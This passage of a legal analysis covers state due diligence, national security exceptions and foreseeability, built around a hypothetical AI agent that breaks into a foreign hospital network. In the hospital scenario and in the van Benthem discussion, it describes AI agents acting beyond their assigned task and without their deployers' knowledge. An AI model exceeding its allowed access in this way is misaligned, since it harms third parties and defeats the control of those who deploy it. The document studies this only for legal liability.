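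The care required also rises with the danger. The Commission's articles cover both activities with a high probability of significant harm and those with a low probability of disastrous harm. Some of the accidents that governments worry about with advanced AI are unlikely but could be very large, so a government could not excuse weak supervision merely by showing that a disaster was improbable.

Even so, this is a duty of conduct. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the Court held that a duty to prevent requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, but does not require it to succeed.

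### The climate opinion

The 2025 opinion is the Court's fullest account of due diligence. The judges held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm also protects the climate, and that the standard of due diligence for protecting it is "stringent". They rejected some governments' argument that the no-harm rule covers only direct damage from one state to another, and not a global process to which every country contributes.

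Their reasons were that the best available science had established the risk beyond dispute, and that the risk was universal and urgent. Not all of this applies to AI, since experts disagree much more about the dangers of advanced AI than about whether greenhouse gases warm the planet. A lawyer for B would therefore do better to rely on the ordinary standard, which already becomes more demanding as the probability and seriousness of harm increase. For a powerful enough system, the result might be much the same.

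The Court's treatment of risk is easier to apply to AI. The duty can arise before any damage occurs, and a state must consider long-term risks and the combined effect of activities that seem harmless individually. It must also "actively pursue" the scientific information it needs to assess the danger. New knowledge can raise the standard, as can new affordable technology that would reduce the risk. A state must assess in advance any planned activity that could cause significant harm across a border, and it may have to notify and consult the countries at risk.

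The climate opinion also confirms that a government's failure to regulate private companies may itself be a wrongful act. The judges added that granting licences and subsidies for fossil fuels may form part of such a failure. By analogy, A would not break the law merely by giving its developer land and cheap electricity, but this support would be relevant if A had done little to control the dangers of the industry it was helping to expand.

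The Court held that the duty to cooperate does not require states to conclude any particular treaty, but they must make good-faith efforts to arrive at collective action. They may not present their contributions as purely voluntary and closed to outside scrutiny. If a similar duty applied to AI, a leading state could still decline a proposed AI treaty, but it would find it hard to justify refusing all serious discussion of shared dangers. It is far from certain that such a duty applies. The Court pointed to the general commitment to cooperation in the UN Charter, but it found a customary duty only for protecting the environment.

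The judges repeated their earlier view that the ICCPR applies when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad, but said they did not need to decide when a state does so. They neither adopted nor rejected the idea that control over a source of harm is enough to establish jurisdiction. They said that human rights law and environmental law inform each other, and that states must take their human rights obligations into account when carrying out their environmental ones. This could help B argue that the patients' lives and health are relevant to how much care A should have taken, but it does not give the patients a claim of their own.

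Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one describes customary law, which is binding. Foster observes in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that the customary duties will bind the United States even outside the Paris Agreement. She also thinks the opinion strengthens due diligence as a global regulatory standard, because the Court's analysis of that agreement implies that due diligence is the test for any duty of conduct. This is of limited help for AI, because a test of whether a state has performed its duties does not create new duties.

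### Does the rule cover AI?

Coco and Dias argue that international law applies to new technologies unless a rule provides otherwise, so the *Corfu Channel* and no-harm rules cover AI as they cover older sources of danger. A government that let companies on its territory use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad, with a model trained on faces from other groups, should know that the system could fail and injure people's rights. In their view, a government cannot use AI's unpredictability as an excuse, because it already knows about it.

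That last argument is too broad on its own, because nearly every complex technology can fail in ways its makers did not expect. *Corfu Channel* requires more than a general awareness that harm may occur on a state's territory. The argument is stronger when officials know about a particular kind of failure, such as AI agents breaking into networks outside their assigned task.

A more basic objection is that states have no general duty of due diligence. They have accepted it only in particular fields, such as the environment and the protection of diplomats, and on this view lawyers cannot extend it to AI by analogy. History gives this objection some support. In *La diligence due en droit international*, a 2024 proposal to the International Law Commission, Ridings recounts that the jurist who first led the Commission's work on cross-border harm meant to cover every activity on a state's territory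 that injured other countries. The Commission narrowed the project to the physical environment, and its 2001 articles apply only to physical uses of territory with physical effects abroad. A data centre is a physical use of territory, but software caused the harm in B through a network.

Coco and Dias reply that the Commission narrowed its project for practical reasons, and that the underlying rule is older than modern environmental law. They cite early disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. They also argue in *Cyber Due Diligence* that states can have duties in cyberspace without agreeing to a special rule for it, and that a patchwork of existing duties may cover much of what such a rule would. This is convincing for an attack that kills patients, which resembles the injuries in the older cases. It is much less convincing for disinformation or the interception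 of private data, which Coco and Dias also include, because states have never agreed on how far the rule covers harm that is not physical.

The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this. Its *Due diligence in international law* (2025) records that it took up the topic that year and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, as special rapporteur. Her 2024 proposal had named AI development as one of the new areas in which due diligence is relevant. A notice for one of her lectures, on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, leaves open whether the climate opinion allows for a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests or confines due diligence to a standard attached to other duties.

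Her first report, dated March 2026, surveys the history and identifies the questions to answer. When the Commission debated it in July, its members were still far from agreeing on the legal character of due diligence. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) warned his fellow members that rules from environmental law might fit other fields only "through distortion". He suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation, the duty of prevention as its environmental version, and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state has complied. The threshold of significant harm and the duty to carry out impact assessments would then belong to the environmental version. B could rely on the no-harm rule but might have to find other authority for an impact assessment of AI.

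### What governments accept in cyberspace

Governments have argued about this question for years in relation to hacking, and their positions are the best available guide to how they would respond to claims about AI. UNIDIR traces the debate to a 2015 report by a UN group of government experts. The report included a voluntary norm, rather than a legal duty, that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. In 2021 another group added that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful act or has been notified of it in good faith. It also said that states do not have to monitor all online activity in their territory.

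Governments disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is a binding duty. Coco and Dias note that Finland, France and the Netherlands have called it both a principle and an obligation, and Germany and Japan also accept a binding duty. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice and *opinio juris* to support a general obligation of due diligence in international law. The United Kingdom considered that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule in cyberspace, and Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* also discusses differences between European and Chinese views.

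The American position is a serious obstacle because customary law gives particular weight to the states with the most at stake. But the United States won the *Trail Smelter* case, which makes it awkward for it to maintain that a state's duty covers only particular kinds of harm. A government that denies there is a special cyber rule must still explain why a fatal cyberattack on a hospital falls outside *Corfu Channel*, which concerned an armed danger at sea rather than an environmental one.

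The three versions of the duty would treat the hospital case differently.

| Version | What the state must prevent | What it must know | Main difficulty for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corfu Channel* rule | Acts contrary to another state's rights | It knew, or should have known, of the act | Identifying a right of B that a private company's agent infringed |
| No-harm rule | Significant harm across a border, even from lawful activity | A risk that it could have discovered | Showing that the rule extends beyond the environment |
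| UN cyber norm | Internationally wrongful acts using information technology | It was aware, or received a notification in good faith | The norm is voluntary, and a private company's act is not normally an internationally wrongful act |

The no-harm rule suits B best because B could base its claim on the danger to its patients, without having to show that the developer had broken international law.

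### An intrusion nobody intended

If A's own intelligence service had been running the agent, B could also argue that A had breached its duty to respect B's sovereignty, which applies to a state's own conduct. The international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem examines this duty in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, published on EJIL: Talk! in October 2026 after several incidents in which companies' AI agents had broken into outside systems. She asks what would follow if a state used an AI model to defend itself and the model, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it, carried out an operation that interfered with another state's sovereignty.

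Van Benthem starts from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. According to the manual, a state can violate another state's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity, or by interfering with or taking over its inherently governmental functions. Disabling hospital equipment inside B fits the first description fairly well. It fits the second less clearly, because running a hospital is less clearly governmental than holding an election or collecting taxes. Van Benthem notes that designating AI systems and data centres as critical infrastructure, as the United Kingdom did with data centres in 2024, may also affect how sovereignty-based duties apply to them.

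The hardest issue is whether a state can breach the duty to respect sovereignty without intending to. The general law of state responsibility does not require intent unless the particular rule does. If this duty does not require intent, A would be responsible for its service's agent even if the service had tested it with great care. If it does, B would have to argue instead that A was careless. States that want to deploy autonomous cyber agents therefore have a reason to prefer a rule that requires intent, which would leave their victims to bear the losses from an accident.

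Van Benthem's analysis assumes that the duty exists in customary law, which the United Kingdom does not accept. The analysis also concerns a state's own AI systems. In the original hospital case, the developer is private, so B would still need to show that A had failed to supervise it.

### The hospital case

B would have to show that A should have recognised the risk beforehand. Reports of similar intrusions would again be useful evidence. So would A's repeal of the rule on reporting safety tests, because a government that must seek information about a danger cannot easily defend itself by saying it lacked information it chose to stop collecting.

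A's power over the developer and the seriousness of the harm are hard to dispute, so the remaining question is whether A took reasonable care. The Court's account of due diligence suggests which measures would count in A's favour.

| | Would help to show due diligence | Would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Binding limits on the outside systems an agent can reach, with inspections and penalties | A voluntary pledge by the developer that no official checks |
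| Information | Compulsory reports on safety tests and past intrusions, and staff able to assess them | Relying on press reports after repealing the reporting rule |
| Assessment | A study before release of the risks to networks in other countries | A study of the risks to A's own citizens only |
| Warning | Telling B promptly about a known danger to its hospitals | Telling only the developer's other customers |
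| Response | The legal power and technical means to have an agent shut down quickly | An inquiry that opens weeks after the attack |

Coco and Dias would demand more in some respects. They recommend impact assessments from design to deployment, with checks on a system's training data and its behaviour in unexpected conditions. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions, they think states should avoid machine learning and perhaps return to older kinds of software that programmers can verify. They wrote this in 2021, and following that advice now would rule out nearly all advanced AI. No court is likely to treat such a drastic step as part of reasonable care. Limiting what an AI agent can access and monitoring what it does are more realistic ways to reduce the risk.

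If A had done most of what the middle column lists and the agent had still found a way into the hospital, B would probably lose, because the no-harm rule does not make a state liable for every accident. If A had repealed its reporting rule without replacing it, B would have a strong case, assuming the no-harm rule covers AI.

Winning the case might not bring B any money. Under the climate opinion, a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes damage, but compensation requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the act and the damage. B would have to show that proper supervision would have prevented the attack. In 2007, the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica but awarded Bosnia no compensation, because it could not be certain that Serbia would have prevented the genocide if it had tried.

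It is less clear whether B could have brought a claim before the attack. According to Coco and Dias, a state breaches the *Corfu Channel* rule only when the act occurs, and the no-harm rule only when harm has occurred and the state has not compensated the victim. The 2007 judgment partly supports them, since the Court said that a state violates the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. The more recent climate opinion supports the opposite view, but the judges did not explain how to reconcile it with the 2007 judgment. Before the attack, B would have a stronger case for requesting information and consultation from A than for accusing A of a breach.

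The rule does little about the other effects of AI dominance. If A refuses to export a medical model to B, no harmful activity crosses the border. If A uses B's dependence to dictate B's laws, B is objecting to pressure from A's government, not to a danger that A failed to control.

### What the patients lose

Even if B won completely, the patients' families would have no role in the case, because only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice. The Court can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has not given one. If A took the same position, B would have to negotiate.

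B's government would also decide whether to complain. It might drop the complaint in return for cheaper access to A's models, or never make one because its own health ministry had ignored warnings about the hospital's network security. International law does not generally oblige a government to pursue such a claim, or to pass any compensation on to the victims.

If B stayed silent, other governments could not easily step in. The Court held that duties to protect the climate are owed to all states, because everyone has an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere. A hospital's computer network is not a global commons, so B might be the only one with a right to complain.

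A human rights claim would give the families more, because they could ask for an investigation, a hearing and a remedy in their own names, and their government could not bargain those rights away. Besson's distinction between controlling a danger and controlling a person explains why A's duty of care does not automatically give them such a claim. They might still be able to sue the developer in A's courts if A's law allowed it.

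## National security: the exceptions states claim and who reviews them

State A could admit that it owed a duty of care to the hospital patients in State B, or to B itself, and still argue that national security justified its conduct. Its officials believe A had to back its AI developer and repeal the rule on reporting safety tests to stay ahead of its rivals. Human rights treaties and trade agreements allow for national security in different ways and under different conditions. Governments often treat these allowances as if they were the same, which makes the excuse look broader than it is.

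### Why security might come first

The security-first argument is partly about rights. A government's clearest human rights duties are to the people it governs, and it cannot protect their lives or privacy if a hostile power can shut down their electricity and read their messages. Suppose a rival, State C, is building the same AI systems with less regard for anyone's rights. If A slows down to protect people in B, C may take the lead, and B's hospitals may end up depending on models from a state that does not supervise its developers at all. A's restraint would then have made its own people less safe and left the people of B worse off.

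American officials of both parties have given priority to staying ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said of technologies such as advanced chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in its 2021 report, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply. The legal scholar Afsah starts from a similar premise in *Artificial Intelligence, Law, and National Security*, writing that AI's capabilities "cannot be ignored by states in a competitive, anarchic international system".

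Strategists often compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. A can gain a lead by pressing on if C holds back, and has to press on to avoid falling behind if C does the same. C's officials reason the same way, so both states cut corners. The dilemma explains why a state might refuse to hold back alone, but it also gives A a strong reason to want limits that both sides can check.

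The argument is strongest against a demand that A stop building advanced AI. The hospital case involves much more modest duties of care, such as making the developer report its safety tests to officials or limiting the networks its agents can reach. These precautions would take some time and money, and A would have to show that the delay or expense threatened its lead. They would also protect A, since an agent that can break into a hospital in B can probably break into one in A.

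C can use the same argument, and its officials may well think that A is the unscrupulous rival. If each government could excuse itself by pointing to the other, the law would restrain neither. International law therefore has no general rule that security comes first. A state has to rely on a specific legal device, and there are four main ones.

| Device | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
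| Exclusion from scope | Keeps security activities outside a treaty or law | Duties under all other treaties |
| Limitation clause | Permits a proportionate interference with a right | The right itself, and rights that have no such clause |
| Derogation | Suspends certain rights during an emergency | The right to life and the ban on torture, among others |
| Trade exception | Excuses a breach of a trade agreement | Human rights duties |

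### Leaving security out of a treaty

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), contains three exclusions. A state does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The treaty does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence altogether.

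Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security clause a blanket exemption. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), describing the convention's principles and duties as "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she questions whether anyone can enforce them.

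The national security exemption has limits. The security clause includes an "understanding" that states will carry out the exempted activities in line with international law, including their human rights obligations. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) adds that any interference with rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and, where the relevant human rights treaty requires it, be necessary and proportionate. The exemption applies only so far as an activity relates to national security, so the convention still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has military ones. The defence clause contains no such understanding, but the Council of Europe notes that international law still covers military AI.

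A state that relies on the security exclusion therefore avoids the convention's extra requirements, such as risk assessments and independent oversight, but keeps the human rights duties it already had. It is less clear whether a state loses the exemption, and must apply the whole convention, if its security programme violates those duties. The "understanding" might be only a reminder of them. The convention creates no court to decide this, and article 29 leaves the parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

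The convention is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union, which is not a Council of Europe member, had ratified the convention, in May 2026.

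Even in force, the convention would do little for the patients in B. Article 4 requires states to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights duties, and the Council of Europe explains that the convention is not meant to create new ones. Whether A owed anything to people abroad would still depend on the older treaties. For private companies, each state can either apply the convention's principles, as Norway has said it will, or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Ukraine has chosen the second option.

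Suppose A had joined the convention and claimed that its whole AI industry was a matter of national security because the country must stay ahead. That would be a very broad reading of the national security exclusion, since the agent that broke into the hospital was working for a private customer. The Council of Europe's treatment of dual-use systems also counts against it. The research exclusion would help A more. Much of the race to build the most capable model takes place before release, and the convention would not cover that work unless the testing itself endangered rights, as it might if an agent under test could reach outside networks.

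The EU's AI Act of 2024 similarly excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*). A company that sells one system to both an intelligence service and the police must therefore comply with the Act. If police borrow a military system, the Act covers that use too. EU legislators reasoned that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

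Vogiatzoglou (2024) argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the exclusion conflicts with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court held that national security takes an activity outside EU law only when government authorities carry it out without involving private parties. EU law therefore applies when a government orders a telecoms company to keep data for security reasons. The AI Act's exclusion covers companies as well as governments, so the Court may narrow it. Vogiatzoglou also points out that EU data protection law still applies to many of the excluded systems because they use personal data that companies first collected. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* adds that the EU treaties never required a complete exclusion and that governments must still act proportionately.

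Campaigners fear that governments will use these exclusions for much more than defence against serious threats. ECNL's *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation* reviews the case law and concludes that governments easily stretch the definition of national security, particularly for surveillance and counter-terrorism. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) warn in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that biometric surveillance and algorithmic risk assessments remain largely unregulated when governments use them for national security.

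### Limits inside a right

A limitation clause lets a government interfere with a right for certain purposes while the treaty still applies. The ICCPR allows national security limits on freedom of expression, movement, assembly and association. Any interference must have a clear basis in law, be necessary for its purpose and do no more harm than the purpose justifies. Lawyers call these requirements legality, necessity and proportionality.

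In 1984 a group of experts drew up the Siracusa Principles for applying these clauses. Under the principles, a state may invoke national security only to protect the nation's existence, territorial integrity or political independence against force or the threat of force. The state must justify the limitation, use no more restrictive means than it needs and provide remedies against abuse. The principles are not binding, but the UN Human Rights Committee is similarly strict about limits on expression. It expects a government to show the precise nature of the threat and a direct connection between the threat and the expression the government restricts.

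"We must stay ahead" does not describe a threat of this kind. A lead over C might help A resist an attack, or it might only make A's companies richer. The EU Court's definition in *La Quadrature du Net* helps A more because it covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country's political, economic or social structures. A rival with a large enough AI lead might do that without using force. But Vogiatzoglou explains that the Court distinguishes a severe threat that is present or foreseeable from the general risk of tensions that every state faces. A would need evidence of what C was likely to do with a lead, beyond the fact that C wanted one.

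The two rights most at stake in the hospital, life and health, have no explicit national security exception. ICCPR article 6 forbids the arbitrary taking of life and lists no purposes that justify exceptions. Under ICESCR article 4, a state may limit the right to health only by law, in a way compatible with the right's nature, and "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". The drafters were probably thinking of a government limiting its own people's rights for their common good. It is hard to see how A could use this clause to justify limiting the right to health of patients in B for the sake of A's security.

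Security still matters in the hospital case because A's duty was only to take reasonable measures. A could argue that the reporting rule slowed its developer and helped C. A court could ask how much delay the rule had caused and whether A could have obtained the same information with less burden. Confidential reports to A's own officials would reveal nothing to C and might take very little time. The race with C might explain why A wanted a lighter rule, but not why it needed to have no rule at all.

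The test also applies to surveillance. If A's intelligence service uses a model to search messages from B for signs of a planned attack, A has a specific security purpose and can argue that the search is proportionate. If the service keeps all the messages to train a better model, A would find it very hard to show that this was necessary.

### Suspending rights in an emergency

Derogation goes further than limitation because it suspends some duties altogether for a time. ICCPR article 4 allows it only in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only through measures "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". The measures must be consistent with the state's other international duties and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Article 4 does not list nationality, which leaves foreigners less protected. The Human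 Rights Committee's general comment 29 of 2001 adds that a derogation must be exceptional and temporary.

An AI race fits these conditions badly. A would have to declare that the nation's life was in danger while business and politics carried on much as usual. Under the Siracusa Principles, measures must respond to an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, not just the fear of a potential one. Economic difficulties alone cannot justify derogation either. A race with C could last for decades, and a derogation that lasted as long would not be temporary. The United States did not derogate from the ICCPR even after the attacks of September 2001.

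A valid derogation would not excuse the deaths in the hospital, because under article 4 a state may never suspend the right to life. The ICESCR, which protects the right to health, has no derogation clause. Derogation could help A in a narrower situation. If C launched a massive cyberattack on A's electricity grid, A might suspend some privacy protections until it had stopped the attack.

Courts tend to accept a government's judgment that there is an emergency but examine its response more closely. After September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated from the European Convention to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was an emergency, although al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain when the government declared one. The Court still found the detention disproportionate because the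 law applied only to foreigners, even though some British citizens posed the same kind of threat. Judges might therefore accept A's view of the danger from C but still reject a measure that placed the whole burden on people abroad.

### Trade law and the self-judging claim

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governs trade in goods. Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations: when the action relates to nuclear materials, when it relates to arms or other supplies for a military establishment, and when the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Some governments conclude from the words "which it considers" that the exception is self-judging, meaning that only the state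 invoking it can decide whether it applies.

The International Court of Justice dealt with a differently worded exception in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). A 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries allowed measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests. The United States had mined Nicaragua's ports and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. Because the treaty, unlike the GATT, did not contain the words "it considers", the judges decided for themselves what was necessary. They concluded that neither the mining nor the embargo met that test. The American government had been criticising the same Nicaraguan policies for four years, and the judges had no evidence of how those policies had become a threat to essential security by May 1985. This reasoning could be used against A if A described a long-standing rivalry with C as a sudden emergency.

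*Nicaragua* left open how far a tribunal could review a state's use of a clause that did contain the words "it considers". A WTO panel answered that question in April 2019, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints much of the panel's report. From January 2016, Russia banned some Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and later Kyrgyzstan. It required others to enter through Belarus with special seals and registration cards. Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine these measures because Russia had invoked article XXI. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review the matter, because there were no legal criteria for judging a state's view of its own security.

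The panel disagreed because article XXI limits the exception to three listed situations. If each state could decide for itself whether one of them existed, the list would serve no purpose. A panel can check, as matters of fact, whether there is a war and whether a state acted during it. The panel described an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state". Political or economic disputes qualify only if they give rise to interests in defence or in maintaining law and public order.

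Once there is an emergency, review becomes much lighter. The panel let each member define its essential security interests in good faith, and asked only whether the measure was a plausible way to protect them. Relations between Russia and Ukraine clearly met the definition of an emergency after 2014, and the panel found the restrictions plausible. Russia therefore won the case, although the panel rejected its argument that nobody could review its decision. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* describes this outcome as unusual for a WTO dispute.

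Panels applied the same approach against the United States in December 2022. In 2018 President Trump had put tariffs on steel and aluminium from most of the world, including allies, saying that imports threatened national security. In cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, the panels found no emergency in international relations that could justify the tariffs. Later in December 2022, another panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. The United States had cited the loss of freedom and human rights in Hong Kong, but the panel did not think relations had deteriorated enough to be an emergency.

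The US government rejected the WTO rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. The Office of the US Trade Representative said that the United States would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" and would keep the tariffs (USTR, 2022). It claimed that the United States had held for over 70 years that WTO dispute settlement cannot review national security. The trade lawyer Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, calls this a self-serving reinterpretation of history.

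The negotiating history partly supports each side. Weiler and colleagues show that the American delegate who explained the exception in 1947 warned that exempting any measure related to security "would permit anything under the sun". His example of an emergency was the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it was already controlling its exports and imports. But he also thought that a country at war must be able to determine its own security interests. His words support the 2019 panel fairly well, since the panel let members define their interests but not the situation they were in.

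The United States then appealed. *WTO finds US metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified* explains that the WTO's Appellate Body had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States was blocking new appointments. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* concludes that the appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely, so the United States did not have to change the tariffs. The United States also said it would seek an authoritative interpretation of article XXI from the WTO's members.

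If state A restricted exports to state B to stay ahead of state C, it would need to identify one of the situations in article XXI of the GATT. A real danger of war with C might qualify if B were likely to pass the goods on, but competition for markets would not. A could also rely on the provision about military supplies if chips were going directly or indirectly to an army. The WTO's agreement on services has a similar exception for AI models that a company provides as an online service.

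A 2020 WTO panel ruling against Saudi Arabia suggests a further limit. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break in relations with Qatar was an emergency, and that this could plausibly explain why it had prevented a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But the panel found that the emergency did not explain why Saudi authorities had failed to prosecute a private company that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes. By analogy, tension with C might explain why A restricted exports, but not why it failed to supervise a company whose agent attacked a hospital in a third country.

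### Why a trade exception does not excuse a rights breach

Winning a trade dispute would not give A a defence to a human rights claim. Article XXI of the GATT begins "Nothing in this Agreement shall be construed", so it creates exceptions only to the GATT. WTO panels decide governments' complaints under WTO agreements and cannot decide whether a patient's right to health has been violated. The GATT could allow A to ban an export, and A could still be accountable under the ICESCR for the ban's effect on people in B, if it owed them a duty. For the same reason, losing a trade case would not show that A had violated anyone's human rights.

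A might instead plead necessity, a general defence in the law of state responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state may plead necessity only if its act was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril" (article 25). The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty was owed, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot use the defence if it helped to create the danger, if the duty itself excludes the defence, or if the act breached a peremptory norm.

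The leading case on the defence of necessity is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), about Hungary's decision to abandon a system of dams it was building with Czechoslovakia. Hungary said the project threatened the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted that these were essential interests but thought the dangers were too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them. It also held that a state is not the sole judge of whether the conditions for necessity are met. But the court said that a danger far in the future can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable, an argument security strategists might use.

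A would have to prove that C's eventual dominance was certain, that it would gravely endanger A, and that loosening supervision of the developer was the only way to prevent it. But A could instead have spent more on defence, worked with allies or sought a verified agreement with C. A may also have contributed to the danger by racing C. The survival of patients is an essential interest of B's as well. Pleading necessity is especially difficult under the ICCPR, because article 4 sets its own rules for emergencies, including a ban on suspending the right to life. That ban would mean very little if a state could avoid it by pleading necessity.

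### When nobody reviews the claim

A state may never have to defend its security argument before anyone with the power to reject it, partly because of secrecy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged an American programme for intercepting the communications of foreigners abroad. Only the government knew whose communications it was intercepting, and the US Supreme Court dismissed the case because the challengers could not show that theirs were being intercepted or were certain to be.

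Other people know what a state did to them but cannot get a court to hear the evidence. The CIA held Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, in a secret prison in Afghanistan in 2004 after mistaking him for a terrorism suspect. American courts dismissed his lawsuit because it would have exposed state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights had no power over the United States, but in 2012 he won a case there against Macedonia, which had handed him to the CIA. The families in B could face a similar problem if A classified the developer's safety tests.

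Judges also hesitate to overrule security officials. In the Ramstein case, the German Constitutional Court gave weight to the government's view of American drone strikes. Some deference is reasonable because a judge has no good way to tell whether a six-month delay would let C overtake A. But a judge can ask, without forecasting the AI race, whether officials considered the danger to people abroad, what evidence they had and whether they looked at less harmful options.

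Stricter limits on security claims do not come with stronger review. A WTO member can bring another member before a panel without its consent, but the WTO's security exception is broad, and a losing state can block the ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that no longer functions. Human rights law has much narrower security exceptions, but neither the United States nor China allows individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires each party to set up independent oversight, but a party could exclude its security programmes.

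Governments could close some of this gap without a new treaty. Under Article 3(2) of the convention, a state is "not required" to apply it to national security, but a government could choose to, or its parliament could insist on it. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) urges states to stop using defence or national security as a blanket justification for military AI, and to demonstrate legality, necessity, proportionality and independent oversight instead. It also calls for a moratorium on using AI in decisions about force until there are adequate rules, but a state in an AI race is much less likely to accept a moratorium. According to ECNL, a new Council of Europe handbook on AI and human rights explains how existing protections apply in sensitive areas such as national security. The handbook is only guidance, but it could help judges and oversight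 bodies work out what to ask.

Secrecy need not rule out review. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which had refused to examine the foreigners' complaints in *Wieder*, can consider classified evidence in private. It can also decide, on assumed facts, whether surveillance would be lawful, so the government does not have to confirm what it did. A could create a similar body for AI and let people abroad bring complaints to it.

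For the hospital case, the most useful change would be to adopt the distinction in *La Quadrature du Net* and exempt only what a government's own security services do. The developer would remain under ordinary supervision, however important it was to A's lead over C. An independent regulator could inspect the developer's safety tests in confidence and announce whether the developer had followed the rules, without publishing anything that would help C catch up.

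## Is harm to foreigners from advanced AI foreseeable enough to create a duty?

State A needs a security excuse only if it had a duty, and most arguments for a duty to people abroad depend on what A could foresee. Foreseeability matters under the Maastricht Principles, general comment 36 and the no-harm rule, but it would make no difference under the European Court's control test.

A government may know much more about some dangers of AI than others. It might have reports of AI agents breaking into foreign networks, suspect that criminals will use a model to attack power stations, and consider human extinction far-fetched. The most detailed legal argument for a duty starts with extinction, which is the hardest danger to prove.

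### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that under the precautionary principle states must regulate AI even though scientists disagree about whether it threatens human survival. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration concerned the environment, but later treaties applied the principle to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and an EU court extended it to health and consumer safety in 2002. Druzin and colleagues conclude that precaution is now a general principle of international law and covers any technology that might do irreversible harm.

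They also argue that the principle requires, rather than merely permits, states to act. In 2011 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal held that states sponsoring seabed mining companies must respond to "plausible indications of potential risks", and that ignoring such signs would breach their duty of due diligence. Druzin and colleagues would go further and make developers prove that a product is safe before selling it, because developers hold most of the information. They admit that reversing the burden of proof in this way does not yet have enough international support.

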